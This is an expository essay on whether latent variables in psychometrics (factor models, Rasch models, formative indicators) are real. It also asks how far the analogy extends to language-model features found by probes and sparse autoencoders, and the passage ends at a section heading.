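# Realism about latent variables in psychometrics and what it implies for neural network features

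## What is a latent variable, and in what sense might a network feature be one?

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers do not observe directly but posit to explain or summarise quantities they do observe. General intelligence, extraversion and depression are examples. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental attributes, relies on latent variables because psychologists can record a person's answers to a test but not the ability that supposedly produced them. Psychologists usually start from correlations between scores. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on arithmetic and on puzzles with shapes, and one unmeasured ability that affects all three scores would explain this. Psychometricians have disagreed for over a century about whether such a variable is a real cause of the scores or a convenient summary of them.

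A similar question arises for neural networks. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and many of these numbers rise and fall together as the text changes. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, explain this pattern in terms of "features", which are properties such as "this text is a legal citation" that the network supposedly represents and uses. Nobody wrote these features into the network, so researchers have to infer them. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) explicitly treats learned representations as analogues of the latent variables in factor analysis, the method that psychologists devised for test scores. How good the analogy is depends on the details of both models.

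### The one-factor model

Let $x_i$ be a person's score on test $i$. The simplest model in factor analysis is

$$x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $\eta$ (eta) is the factor, a continuous latent variable. Each person has one value of $\eta$, which enters the equation for every test. The loading $\lambda_i$ (lambda) is how much the expected score on test $i$ changes when the factor rises by one unit. The term $\varepsilon_i$ (epsilon) stands for everything else that affects the score on test $i$, such as a skill specific to that test or luck on the day. The observed scores $x_i$ are called the indicators of the factor.

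We can rescale the scores and the factor to mean zero and variance one without loss of generality, because their units are arbitrary. The substantive assumptions are that $\varepsilon_i$ is uncorrelated with $\eta$ and that the $\varepsilon$ terms of different tests are uncorrelated with each other. Shalizi (2016) stresses in the textbook chapter *Factor Models* that these assumptions give the model its predictive power and are also the ones that could be wrong.

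From them it follows how strongly any two tests correlate. For standardised variables the correlation is just the expected product:

$$E[x_i x_j] = \lambda_i\lambda_j E[\eta^2] + \lambda_i E[\eta\varepsilon_j] + \lambda_j E[\eta\varepsilon_i] + E[\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j] = \lambda_i \lambda_j .$$

The last three terms vanish by assumption and $E[\eta^2]$ is one, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

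Take four tests with loadings 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The model implies six correlations:

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.30 |

Six correlations that come from only four loadings cannot vary freely. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of two correlations: 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42. All three equal 0.168, because each is the product of all four loadings. These equalities are the tetrad equations. Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who introduced the model in 1904, found that they held roughly in schoolchildren's grades and concluded that a general intelligence must exist. Shalizi notes that the one-factor model is wrong if the equations fail, but that their success doesn't prove there is a single factor, because other models imply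 the same equations.

The correlations also give back the loadings. Multiply test 1's correlations with tests 2 and 3 and divide by the correlation between tests 2 and 3:

$$\frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64 = \lambda_1^2 ,$$

so the first loading is 0.8 (or −0.8, since which end of the factor counts as "high" is a convention). This is the attraction of the method. Nobody has observed $\eta$, yet the correlations among the observed scores fix how strongly each test depends on it, provided that the model is true.

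### Local independence, factor scores and principal components

Suppose a psychologist could pick out people who all have the same value of $\eta$. Their scores would still differ, but only through the $\varepsilon$ terms, and these are uncorrelated across tests. Within this group the correlation of 0.56 between tests 1 and 2 would drop to zero. This is local independence: the indicators are uncorrelated once the latent variable is held fixed. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, distinguishes this weak form from a strong one, on which no statistical dependence of any kind remains:

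$$P(x_1, \dots, x_p \mid \eta) = P(x_1 \mid \eta) \cdots P(x_p \mid \eta).$$

Either form of local independence rules out indicators that influence each other directly. Bollen describes a questionnaire on morale and sense of belonging in which each answer partly influences the next. Local independence fails there, so under a definition based on it, morale and belonging are not latent variables in this questionnaire, though they would be if respondents forgot each answer before giving the next. Bollen sees this as a reason to prefer a broader definition.

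Loadings describe tests, so to describe a particular person a psychologist computes a factor score, an estimate of that person's $\eta$ from their test results. A common method weights the test results to minimize the expected squared error, which in the one-factor model makes each test's weight proportional to $\lambda_i / (1 - \lambda_i^2)$. For the four tests above, the weights are about 0.48, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.14. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on every test gets a factor score of about 1.12.

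The estimate is uncertain even though the example treats the loadings as known. *Factor analysis through the lens of prediction* gives the general formula for the uncertainty that remains about a person's factor values when all the variables are normally distributed. By that formula, these four tests leave about 22% of the factor's variance undetermined, which means a standard deviation of 0.46 around each factor score. More tests would reduce this uncertainty, but no finite set of imperfect tests would eliminate it.

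Factor analysis is easy to confuse with principal component analysis (PCA), which also replaces many variables with a few. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with weights chosen to keep as much of their variance as possible. PCA is designed to reproduce the scores, whereas factor analysis is designed to reproduce the correlations between them. PCA involves no hypothesis about what produced the scores, and each person's value on a component is exact because it is calculated directly from their scores. The two methods give different answers on the same data. In the four-test example, the first principal component correlates with the tests at about 0.83, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.65. Each correlation is higher than the test's true loading because the component is built from the tests and so includes part of each test's own $\varepsilon$. Treated as loadings, these correlations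 would predict a correlation of 0.65 between tests 1 and 2, but the actual figure is 0.56.

Factor analysis also commits its user to more than PCA does. Shalizi observes that a factor model restricts which correlations are possible, so data can refute it, and that it can be read as an account of how latent variables produce the data. PCA can be run on any data and provides no such account. Factors therefore raise the question of whether the posited variable is real in a way that principal components don't.

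### Directions, superposition and dictionaries

For each input, a neural network computes a list of $d$ numbers at each layer. This list is the activation vector, written $h$ here, and it is a point in $d$-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed vector in that space along which researchers think some property varies, such as how positive a text's sentiment is. Researchers usually look for a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activation vector whether the input has the property. Probes work well for a wide range of properties, including sentiment and the state of a board game.

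The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such results. In a typical version, stated in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), language models represent meaningful concepts as approximately linear directions in their activations. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), researchers disagree about whether the hypothesis means that each feature has a one-dimensional direction, or makes the more demanding claim that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one.

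Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers had often treated as equivalent. Linear representation says that the activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

$$h = \sum_j z_j a_j ,$$

where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ on the input and $a_j$ is its representation vector. Linear accessibility says that a linear probe can recover each value: there is a probe vector $b_j$ whose inner product with $h$ is close to $z_j$. The vectors $a_j$ and $b_j$ need not point the same way. Psychometrics has the same distinction. In the four-test example the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, but the weights for estimating the factor are 0.48, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.14, which is a different direction in the space of test scores. How a variable shows up in the observations is one question, and how best to read it off them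 is another.

Most features don't have a neuron, that is, a coordinate of the activation vector, to themselves. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

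For example, three features can fit into two dimensions as long as they are rarely active together. If their directions are unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, any two have an inner product of −0.5. When only feature A is active, with value 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero recovers the correct values. When A and B are both active with value 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B both come out at half their true value, a distortion researchers call interference.

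Larger spaces can fit far more features, because a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions on the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough for linear probes to recover all of them to within a fixed error. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also prove that this is nearly the best possible with linear probes, while non-linear decoding can work with about $k \log (m/k)$ dimensions. These results show how much a space of a given size can hold, but they don't show that a trained language model fills it in this way.

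If features overlap, researchers need some method of pulling them apart without knowing in advance what they are. The most common one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc} h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec} .$$

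The first equation, the encoder, multiplies the activation vector by a matrix $W_{enc}$, adds a constant vector $b_{enc}$, and applies a function $\sigma$ that leaves most entries at zero and none negative. The result $z$ lists how active each dictionary entry is on this input. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each activation $z_j$ by the corresponding column $d_j$ of $W_{dec}$ and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat h$. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the loss

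$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{reg}(z)$$

small. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the optional second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises solutions in which too many entries are active. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the largest activations. In their main experiments, on the language model GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 entries and allowed 64 of them to be active at a time. Each entry, with its direction $d_j$ and its activation $z_j$ on each input, is a dictionary feature.

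### Setting the two side by side

With several factors, the psychometric model becomes $x_i = \sum_k \lambda_{ik}\eta_k + \varepsilon_i$. Coordinate $i$ of an activation vector is similarly a sum of dictionary activations times decoder entries, plus a constant and the SAE's reconstruction error. The dictionary activations correspond to the factors $\eta_k$, the decoder entries to the loadings $\lambda_{ik}$, and the reconstruction error to the residual $\varepsilon_i$.

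| Factor analysis of test scores | Sparse autoencoder on a network |
|---|---|
| A person | An input to the network |
| A test | A coordinate of the activation vector |
| The loadings of all tests on one factor | The decoder vector of one dictionary feature |
| A factor score | A feature's activation on one input |
| The unexplained part of a score, $\varepsilon_i$ | The reconstruction error in one coordinate |

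The match in the second and third rows is close to exact. A loading is the change in a test's expected score per unit of the factor, and a decoder entry is the change in a coordinate's reconstructed value per unit of the feature's activation. The match in the last row is looser, because the factor model requires the leftover parts to be uncorrelated across tests, which gives it local independence, while an SAE's loss only penalizes the size of the errors. In this respect an SAE is more like PCA, since it aims to reconstruct the activation vectors themselves rather than the correlations between coordinates.

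The two methods also differ over numbers. A factor model has fewer factors than indicators, usually far fewer, while an SAE has more dictionary entries than the activation vector has coordinates. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Between 512 neurons there are 130,816 correlations, and 4,000 decoder vectors contain over two million numbers, so correlations alone could never determine them. Even a perfect reconstruction proves little. A dictionary made of each coordinate axis and its negative, 1,024 entries in all, would rebuild every activation vector of that layer exactly and explain nothing. What constrains an SAE is sparsity. Psychometricians assume that a few factors exist and that everyone has some value on each of them. The assumption behind an SAE is almost the reverse, that there are a great many features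 and that hardly any of them apply to a given input. (Factor analysts have an ambiguity of their own, since they can rotate a set of factors into another that fits equally well.)

A factor model describes differences between people, each of whom takes the tests once or a few times. The data for an SAE come from a single network with fixed weights that processes millions of different inputs, which is more like giving one person an enormous number of tests. Bollen recounts how classical test theory defines a person's "true score" by an impossible experiment, in which the psychologist repeats the same test indefinitely and earlier attempts never affect later ones. This experiment is easy to run on a network, because the same input gives the same activation vector, apart from numerical rounding. An SAE's reconstruction error therefore reflects the limits of its dictionary, not measurement error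 of the kind that psychologists worry about. The parallel with human testing is much closer when researchers apply the ordinary factor model to language models' performance on tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), for example, treats a model's capabilities as latent variables with evaluation results as their indicators.

Perhaps the most important difference is how much access researchers have to a network. As Anthropic points out, they can record the activation of every neuron at once, silence or stimulate neurons, and test the network on any input they like. They can also add a direction to the activations (steering) or remove it (ablation) and watch the output change. Psychologists cannot raise a person's $\eta$ by one unit, keep everything else about the person the same, and repeat the test. Interventions on networks therefore provide a kind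 of evidence that psychometrics mostly lacks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from the activations shows only that the information can be decoded from them, whereas a change in how often the model refuses after the activations are edited shows that the edit has an effect under the conditions tested.

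### Is a dictionary feature latent at all?

Given this access, it's fair to doubt whether the word "latent" applies. Bollen reviews a definition by the psychologist Peter Bentler, under which a variable is latent only if the model's equations don't let us write it as a function of observed variables alone. A dictionary feature's activation fails this test because the encoder equation is such a function. Under Bollen's own, broader definition, a variable is latent in a given sample if at least some of the cases have no recorded value for it. Temperature, for example, was latent until there were accurate thermometers. A dictionary feature's activation has a value on every input, so it isn't latent by this definition either. In psychometric terms, it is a score, like a factor score or a principal component.

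The candidate for a latent variable is the thing the score is supposed to measure. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two, but its vocabulary is nearly the opposite of the psychometric one. It uses "latent" for the learned component of the SAE, which anyone can compute, and "feature" for the property of the model's representations or behaviour that the component may capture. Garg and colleagues instead use "feature" for a property of the text, such as being about dogs, that would exist even if there were no language models. A human reader can often check such a property directly, so it need not be latent, but the reader can't tell from the text whether the network represents the property and uses it.

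The best candidate for a latent variable in a neural network is a feature in Suvorikova and colleagues' sense, with the dictionary activation as an estimate of it. The estimate may be poor, and two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can learn noticeably different dictionaries. Bollen accepts thermometer readings as observations of temperature because their errors are tiny. SAE activations would count as observations too if someone showed that they track the network's own features about as closely. A low reconstruction error can't show this, because the dictionary of coordinate axes has zero error and is still useless.

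## Must a user of latent variable models believe that the variables exist?

Psychologists call a factor score an estimate, which implies that there is something to estimate. Yet many would hesitate to say that general intelligence or extraversion exists in the way that height does. They treat the factor as a convenient way of talking about test scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that this attitude is hard to reconcile with what psychologists do with their models.

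### A symbol, a score and a property

Borsboom and colleagues start by distinguishing two meanings of "latent variable". The formal latent variable is a symbol in a model, such as the $\eta$ in $x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$. Statisticians can prove theorems about it, for example that the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Such theorems follow from the definitions alone, so we can't learn anything about people from them. The operational latent variable is a weighted sum of scores, such as a factor score. Anyone with the data can compute it, whether or not the model is true.

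In practice, psychologists treat the weighted sum as an estimate of $\eta$. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, point out that in many common models of test items, even with an unweighted sum, people with higher scores stand higher on the latent variable on average. But this too is a theorem about the formal variable, and it applies to actual people only if the model does.

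Psychologists give IQ tests to learn about intelligence, so they need some view of what the symbol for the latent variable stands for. Borsboom and colleagues consider three. An entity realist thinks that the latent variable exists independently of measurement. *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, for example, treats the intensity of an emotion as a quantity that is there before anyone tries to measure it. A constructivist thinks that the variable is a construction of the human mind, which need not exist apart from measurement. An operationalist thinks that there is nothing beyond the weighted sum. Operationalism goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept means the same as the set of operations used to measure it.

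### The case against operationalism

Borsboom and colleagues suggest taking any textbook on latent variable models and replacing "latent variable" with "weighted sumscore". The result is nonsense, because a sum of scores can't underlie the answers that went into it. An operationalist could reply that textbooks are loosely written, so the more serious objection to operationalism concerns practice.

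Psychometricians routinely check whether a test is unidimensional, meaning that one latent variable accounts for the answers to all its items. An operationalist can't state this hypothesis, because operationalism treats a variable as nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. On that view, if a test has three items, a, b and c, then items a and b define one variable and items b and c define another, so the whole test can't measure a single variable. The problem is even clearer in adaptive testing, where a computer chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers, so strong candidates get harder questions than weak ones. Two candidates may have hardly any questions in common, yet the examiners rank them on one scale, even though by Bridgman's operationalist criterion they have measured two different things.

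This seems decisive against strict operationalism. Instrumentalism, which treats the latent variable as a tool for prediction or data compression, is harder to refute. Borsboom and colleagues object that an instrumentalist has no principled reason to take the weights for the sum from factor theory. That's true, but an instrumentalist can instead choose whatever weights predict best.

Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, recommends using these models without believing that the variables exist, and calls factors "convenient fictions". One of his examples uses ten questionnaire items about everyday activities, five stereotypically feminine and five stereotypically masculine. The two sets are almost uncorrelated. A score from the feminine items alone is close to a measure of one thing, since a general factor accounts for 71% of its variance, and it correlates with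 the respondent's gender at 0.56. A score from all ten items is a poor measure of any single thing, since a general factor accounts for only 15% of its variance, but it correlates more strongly with gender, at 0.74.

The gain isn't always this large. Five broad personality scales predicted self-reported exercise with a correlation of 0.25, and twenty items chosen only for predicting exercise reached 0.33. For self-rated health, the figures were 0.40 and 0.43. Even so, Revelle's results show that someone who only wants to predict can do without latent variables. But Revelle's method of choosing items doesn't use a latent variable model, so the results don't show that someone can use such a model without believing in the variables.

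### The argument from error

Borsboom and colleagues argue against constructivism mainly from the possibility of being wrong. John and Jane take an intelligence test, a model with one latent variable fits the data, and John gets the higher score. Under the model, Jane could still be the more intelligent of the two, and the probability that she is can be calculated. The four tests in the earlier example leave a standard deviation of 0.46 around each factor score. If John's factor score is 0.4 higher than Jane's and the variables are normally distributed, the probability that Jane stands higher on the factor is about 27%.

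A 27% chance of having ranked two people wrongly makes sense only if there is a right ranking. If intelligence were just the weighted sum, John would be more intelligent by definition, and the ranking couldn't be wrong. Borsboom and colleagues make the same point about loadings and other parameters, because estimation theory is largely a theory of errors, and an error is a distance from a true value. They argue that Bayesians also assume a true value. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over a parameter's possible values, and since these probabilities add up to one, the Bayesian is certain that the parameter has one of those values.

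Their conclusion covers two kinds of realism. Entity realism about electrons is the belief that electrons exist. Realism about theories is the belief that theories of electrons are true or false depending on whether they match the world. Someone can believe that an entity exists without believing that any particular theory of it is true. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright believes in electrons but regards theories about them as idealisations that are false if taken literally. A psychologist could likewise believe in extraversion but doubt that it is normally distributed.

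Borsboom and colleagues think that psychometrics involves both entity realism and realism about theories. They infer entity realism from the form of the usual model, in which the latent variable predicts the answers, whereas a sociologist computes socioeconomic status from income and education. They see no reason to prefer the usual form unless one believes that the variable comes before the answers. They argue that realism about theories follows from the possibility of error. The common remark that all models are wrong doesn't count against this realism, because a model can be wrong only if there is something it gets wrong.

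A constructivist can answer that "true" in statistics should just mean "fits the observable data". Borsboom and colleagues reply that a model with one latent variable sometimes fits as well as a model with two correlated ones. If truth is only fit, a researcher could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that only one exists. This is odd, but they acknowledge that it need not trouble someone who never believed in either variable. They conclude that realism is the natural interpretation of latent variable analysis, not that it is the only possible one. This is weaker than the claim in their abstract that a consistent interpretation requires realism.

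### Why a good fit is not enough

So far the argument concerns what users of the models assume. It gives no reason to think that any particular latent variable exists, and neither does a model that fits well. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this with an example that Wood published in 1978, which uses the Rasch model, a standard model for items that people get either right or wrong. In this model, the probability that person $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

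$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{e^{\theta_i - \beta_j}}{1 + e^{\theta_i - \beta_j}} ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's ability and $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is one half.

If each person tosses ten fair coins and heads count as correct answers, the Rasch model fits perfectly, with every ability and difficulty equal to zero, because the tosses are independent and each has a probability of one half. People still get different numbers of heads. With the difficulties set at zero, the usual estimate of ability is the logarithm of the ratio of heads to tails, which is 1.39 for someone with eight heads and −0.85 for someone with three. The model therefore fits and gives people different ability estimates even though there is no coin-tossing ability.

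A competent psychometrician would notice that the coins don't correlate with each other and that the same people would get unrelated scores in a second round. Items on an intelligence test do correlate, so Wood's example establishes a point of logic but shows little about intelligence. Suppes and Zanotti proved in 1981 that for any three yes-or-no variables with a joint distribution, correlated or not, there is a latent variable that makes them conditionally independent. One such latent variable has eight values, one for each possible pattern of answers. Once its value is fixed, so are all three answers, and no correlation remains. Local independence alone can therefore always be satisfied, and a model can fail only if it also restricts the latent variable, for example to a single dimension on which higher values make every correct answer more likely.

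Even a restricted model can fit when its variable isn't a cause. Revelle analysed 19 body measurements from the United States Air Force and found a general factor that accounts for 53% of the variance of the total score, compared with 66% for a set of 16 ability items. The factor is obviously physical size. But size doesn't cause long arms or a broad chest, because having long arms and a broad chest is part of what being large consists in. (The measurements do have shared causes, such as nutrition in childhood. The factor analysis doesn't identify them.)

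### Staying agnostic

If a model's fit can't establish that its latent variables exist, researchers can still use the model and take no position on whether they do. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defends this attitude for science in general. He holds that to accept a theory is to believe only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it is right about what we can observe. Peterson applies this view to psychometrics in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*.

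Peterson argues most directly against a compromise that the philosopher S. B. Hood proposed in 2013. Hood pointed out that choosing a factor model amounts to proposing a hypothesis, and people can test a hypothesis without believing it. According to Hood, they need only believe that evidence could in principle justify a claim about unobservable things. He made an exception for estimating individual abilities, which he thought does require believing that they exist. Peterson thinks researchers don't need to believe even that much about evidence, only that it can show a model to be empirically adequate.

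Peterson's argument uses a 12-item questionnaire about the satisfaction of psychological needs at work, answered by 1,200 people. An exploratory factor analysis suggests three factors. If researchers follow one common guideline and ignore loadings below 0.3, each factor has four items. Under another guideline, for samples of this size, they count every loading above 0.162. Several items then load on more than one factor and have to be dropped, which leaves two items per factor. Both models fit acceptably, with scores of 0.946 and 0.998 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and 0.9 is the usual minimum. Peterson reasons that if good fit justified believing that a model is true, it would justify believing both of these models. Since they exclude each other, the researcher would be justified in believing a contradiction.

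This argument doesn't work as it stands. Removing items from a factor model leaves a smaller model with the same factors, so if the 12-item model is true, the six-item model is too. Peterson treats them as rivals on the grounds that each factor is defined by four items in one model and two in the other. But this assumes that the items define the factor, which operationalists believe and realists deny. Genuine rivals do exist, but evidence that supports two rivals equally justifies believing neither. And Hood claimed only that evidence could in principle justify such beliefs, not that a single questionnaire does.

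Peterson's positive claim doesn't depend on this argument, and it is plausible. A researcher can fit a factor model, test it on new data and use it for prediction while suspending judgement about whether the factor exists. But it is then unclear why the researcher chose a factor model. In *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017) raise this objection against "descriptivists", who hold that a latent variable is just the variance its indicators share.

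Shared variance can't cause itself, so a descriptivist has to read the model's arrows as "is part of" rather than "causes". A 2014 study found one general factor across ten common mental disorders. If that factor is a cause, it would explain why people with one disorder so often have another, whereas shared variance would only describe the overlap.

Van Bork and colleagues also ask why a summary should discard everything that the indicators don't share. In their example, a person eats vegetables because of a large garden and avoids sugar because of strict parents. Both habits matter to how healthily the person eats, but a factor model assigns the effects of the garden and the parents to the error terms. Principal component analysis would keep them. It also doesn't require local independence, which follows from a common cause but is a strange thing to demand of a summary. The argument shows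 that without a causal hypothesis, there is little reason to prefer factor analysis to simpler methods. It doesn't show that any factor exists, and van Bork and colleagues defend a causal reading only where a common cause is plausible.

### The latent variable as an endless test

The best reply to the argument from error is that John and Jane do have a true ranking, but it need not be a ranking on a hidden cause. The psychometrician Roderick McDonald defended the behaviour-domain view, on which the items in a test are a sample from a much larger domain, such as all the arithmetic problems anyone could set. A person's position on the latent variable is the average score they would get over the entire domain.

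The one-factor model permits this reading. The average of $n$ tests is

$$\bar x_n = \bar\lambda_n\, \eta + \bar\varepsilon_n ,$$

where the bars stand for averages over the tests. The $\varepsilon$ terms are uncorrelated, so they increasingly cancel out as the number of tests grows, and what remains is the factor multiplied by a constant. If every loading is 0.6, the correlation between the average and the factor is

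$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36\,n}{0.36\,n + 0.64}} ,$$

which is 0.83 for four tests, 0.95 for 16 and 0.99 for 100. With an endless series of tests, the average and the factor would rank everyone in the same way. In 1997, Jules Ellis and Brian Junker worked out which conditions the scores in an endless series have to meet for this to hold in a much wider class of models. In those models, one can recover the latent variable from the series even after discarding any finite number of items, so no particular item is essential to it.

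This view answers the argument from error. John's score can be higher than Jane's although Jane would do better over the whole domain, just as a poll can show the wrong candidate ahead. The view also avoids the problem with operationalism, because a test with items a and b and a test with items b and c can sample the same domain, as can the different sets of questions that people get in an adaptive test. Someone who infers the latent variable from a score is then generalising from a sample rather than reasoning from an effect to its cause.

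The view has problems. The domain isn't a collection of actual items, so the latent variable depends on how people would answer questions that nobody has written. A strict empiricist should be as wary of these hypothetical answers as of a hidden ability. Test writers also don't draw items at random. They need some criterion for what belongs in the domain, and if the criterion is that an item must measure arithmetic ability, the definition of the domain already assumes the hidden variable.

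*Reflective measurement models, behavior domains, and common causes* (2013) asks whether a latent variable can be both a domain score and a common cause. One argument it cites against this is that the behaviour-domain view gives better guidance for writing items. This is plausible, since it is easier to judge whether a question is about arithmetic than to find out what causes people's answers to it. Strictly speaking, one variable can't be both, because a domain score includes the item scores and so can't cause them. But if a common cause exists and the one-factor model is true, people rank in the same order on both, so we can't tell from the item scores alone which of the two we are estimating.

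Borsboom and colleagues are therefore right that anyone who ranks people and allows for mistakes must believe in something beyond the observed scores. Users must believe that it is a common cause of the scores only if they also claim that the variable explains the scores, or that changing the variable would change the scores.

### Two accounts of validity

This difference matters for validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In the classic account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave in 1955, a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of lawlike statements that connect constructs with each other and with observations. An anxiety test has construct validity if its scores behave as the network implies. For example, they should rise before an important exam and agree to some extent with what friends report.

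Many kinds of evidence can count, including correlations between items, stability over time and the effects of experiments. Even a high correlation can be unfavourable evidence if the theory implies a low one. When the results don't match the theory, researchers can blame the test or revise the network. On this account, they therefore judge validity after measuring, as *Primacy of theory?* points out, and their judgement can change the theory. None of this requires anxiety to exist independently of the network.

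Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, objects that psychology has no such networks. The laws of physics are precise enough to fix what "mass" means, but the claims about general intelligence, which Borsboom calls "nomological sketchwork", are so vague that they fit many interpretations.

In 2004, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed the simpler rule that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand. Its agreement with other thermometers is evidence of validity but isn't what makes it valid. Successful prediction doesn't make a test valid either, which is why Revelle objects to the rule. Revelle's ten-item score predicts gender very well, but the rule would not count it as a valid measure of any single attribute.

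Suppose reading ability and arithmetic ability correlated perfectly among a school's pupils. A reading test would then show every correlation we expect of an arithmetic test, so it would be a valid test of arithmetic by a purely correlational standard, but not by the causal rule. Cronbach and Meehl could also reject it, but only by appealing to experiments, such as teaching some pupils to read better and seeing whether their arithmetic improves. This suggests that the causal rule is the better definition of measurement, and that their network is mainly a guide to collecting evidence that a test satisfies the rule.

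Applying the 2004 rule with any confidence, though, requires an account of how the attribute produces the answers. Working memory tests have at least a plausible one, which is that remembering a string of digits while counting backwards uses the same limited capacity whatever the digits are. Borsboom spent years looking for similar accounts of general intelligence, neuroticism and other abstract attributes, and eventually conceded that he had failed. By that rule, it is still unclear whether intelligence tests are valid measures of general intelligence.

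## Do indicators reflect the variable or make it up?

The causal rule for validity assumes that the attribute causes the scores. This is plausible for dominance, the tendency to take charge of other people. A dominant person will probably agree with questionnaire items such as "I usually end up leading the group" and "I speak up when I disagree", and dominance is the natural explanation for both answers. Socioeconomic status seems to work the other way round. A pay rise or a degree raises a person's status, but a rise in status doesn't increase their years of schooling.

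Psychometricians distinguish reflective models, in which the latent variable causes its indicators, from formative models, in which the indicators cause the variable or make it up. The choice between them affects how researchers should build and check a scale, and whether the variable can explain anything.

### The two models

The one-factor model is the standard reflective model:

$$x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i .$$

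In a diagram of this model, an arrow runs from the factor $\eta$ to each indicator, and each indicator also receives an arrow from its own $\varepsilon$. For dominance, $\eta$ is the trait and the $x_i$ are the answers to the items. The formative model reverses the arrows:

$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \gamma_3 x_3 + \zeta .$$

For socioeconomic status, the three indicators are income, education and occupational prestige. Each $\gamma$ (gamma) is the change in status when its indicator rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The disturbance $\zeta$ (zeta) covers everything else that affects status. In the diagram, arrows run from the indicators and from $\zeta$ to status ($\eta$), and curved lines between the indicators mark correlations that the model doesn't explain.

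Under the reflective model, two dominance items with high loadings have to correlate. A psychologist who finds no correlation should suspect that something is wrong with the items or the model. The formative model doesn't require its indicators to correlate. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) gives the example of exposure to stress, with indicators such as changing jobs, getting divorced and moving home. All of these can add to a person's stress even if people who change jobs are no more likely than others to divorce. High correlations are a problem in a formative model because they make it hard to tell the effects of the indicators apart.

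Correlations don't necessarily tell us which model is right. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, criticises researchers who conclude that their items must be formative because they barely correlate, when the items may just be poor reflective ones. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that items are reflective because they correlate. Income, education and occupational prestige correlate positively, and a one-factor model with three indicators has as many loadings as there are correlations, so it will usually fit these data perfectly, whether the latent variable causes the indicators or they cause it.

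The models also differ on what happens when a researcher drops an indicator. In the earlier example with four tests, dropping the weakest test raises the undetermined share of the factor's variance from about 22% to 23%, but the remaining tests still estimate the same factor. Dropping income from socioeconomic status leaves an index of education and occupation, which is a different variable. Winning the lottery would raise someone's score on the old index but not on the new one.

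The two models also treat error differently. Each reflective indicator has its own error term, which can absorb careless answers and misread questions. The formative model has only $\zeta$, which stands for causes of status missing from the list, such as family background, and not for measurement error. The model therefore treats income, education and prestige as if they had been recorded exactly, although people misremember their income and coders make mistakes.

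Finally, the weights in a formative model are hard to estimate. The data on the three indicators are their variances and correlations, which the $\gamma$s don't affect, so every set of weights fits equally well. Adding more formative indicators doesn't help. The researcher has to add at least two reflective measures that depend on the variable, directly or through other variables. Bollen and Bauldry do this with five questions about health from a 1991 survey of American adults. They treat one question about a recent illness and two about being hospitalised or disabled as causes of perceived health, and self-rated health and satisfaction with health as its effects.

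### Why principal components are formative

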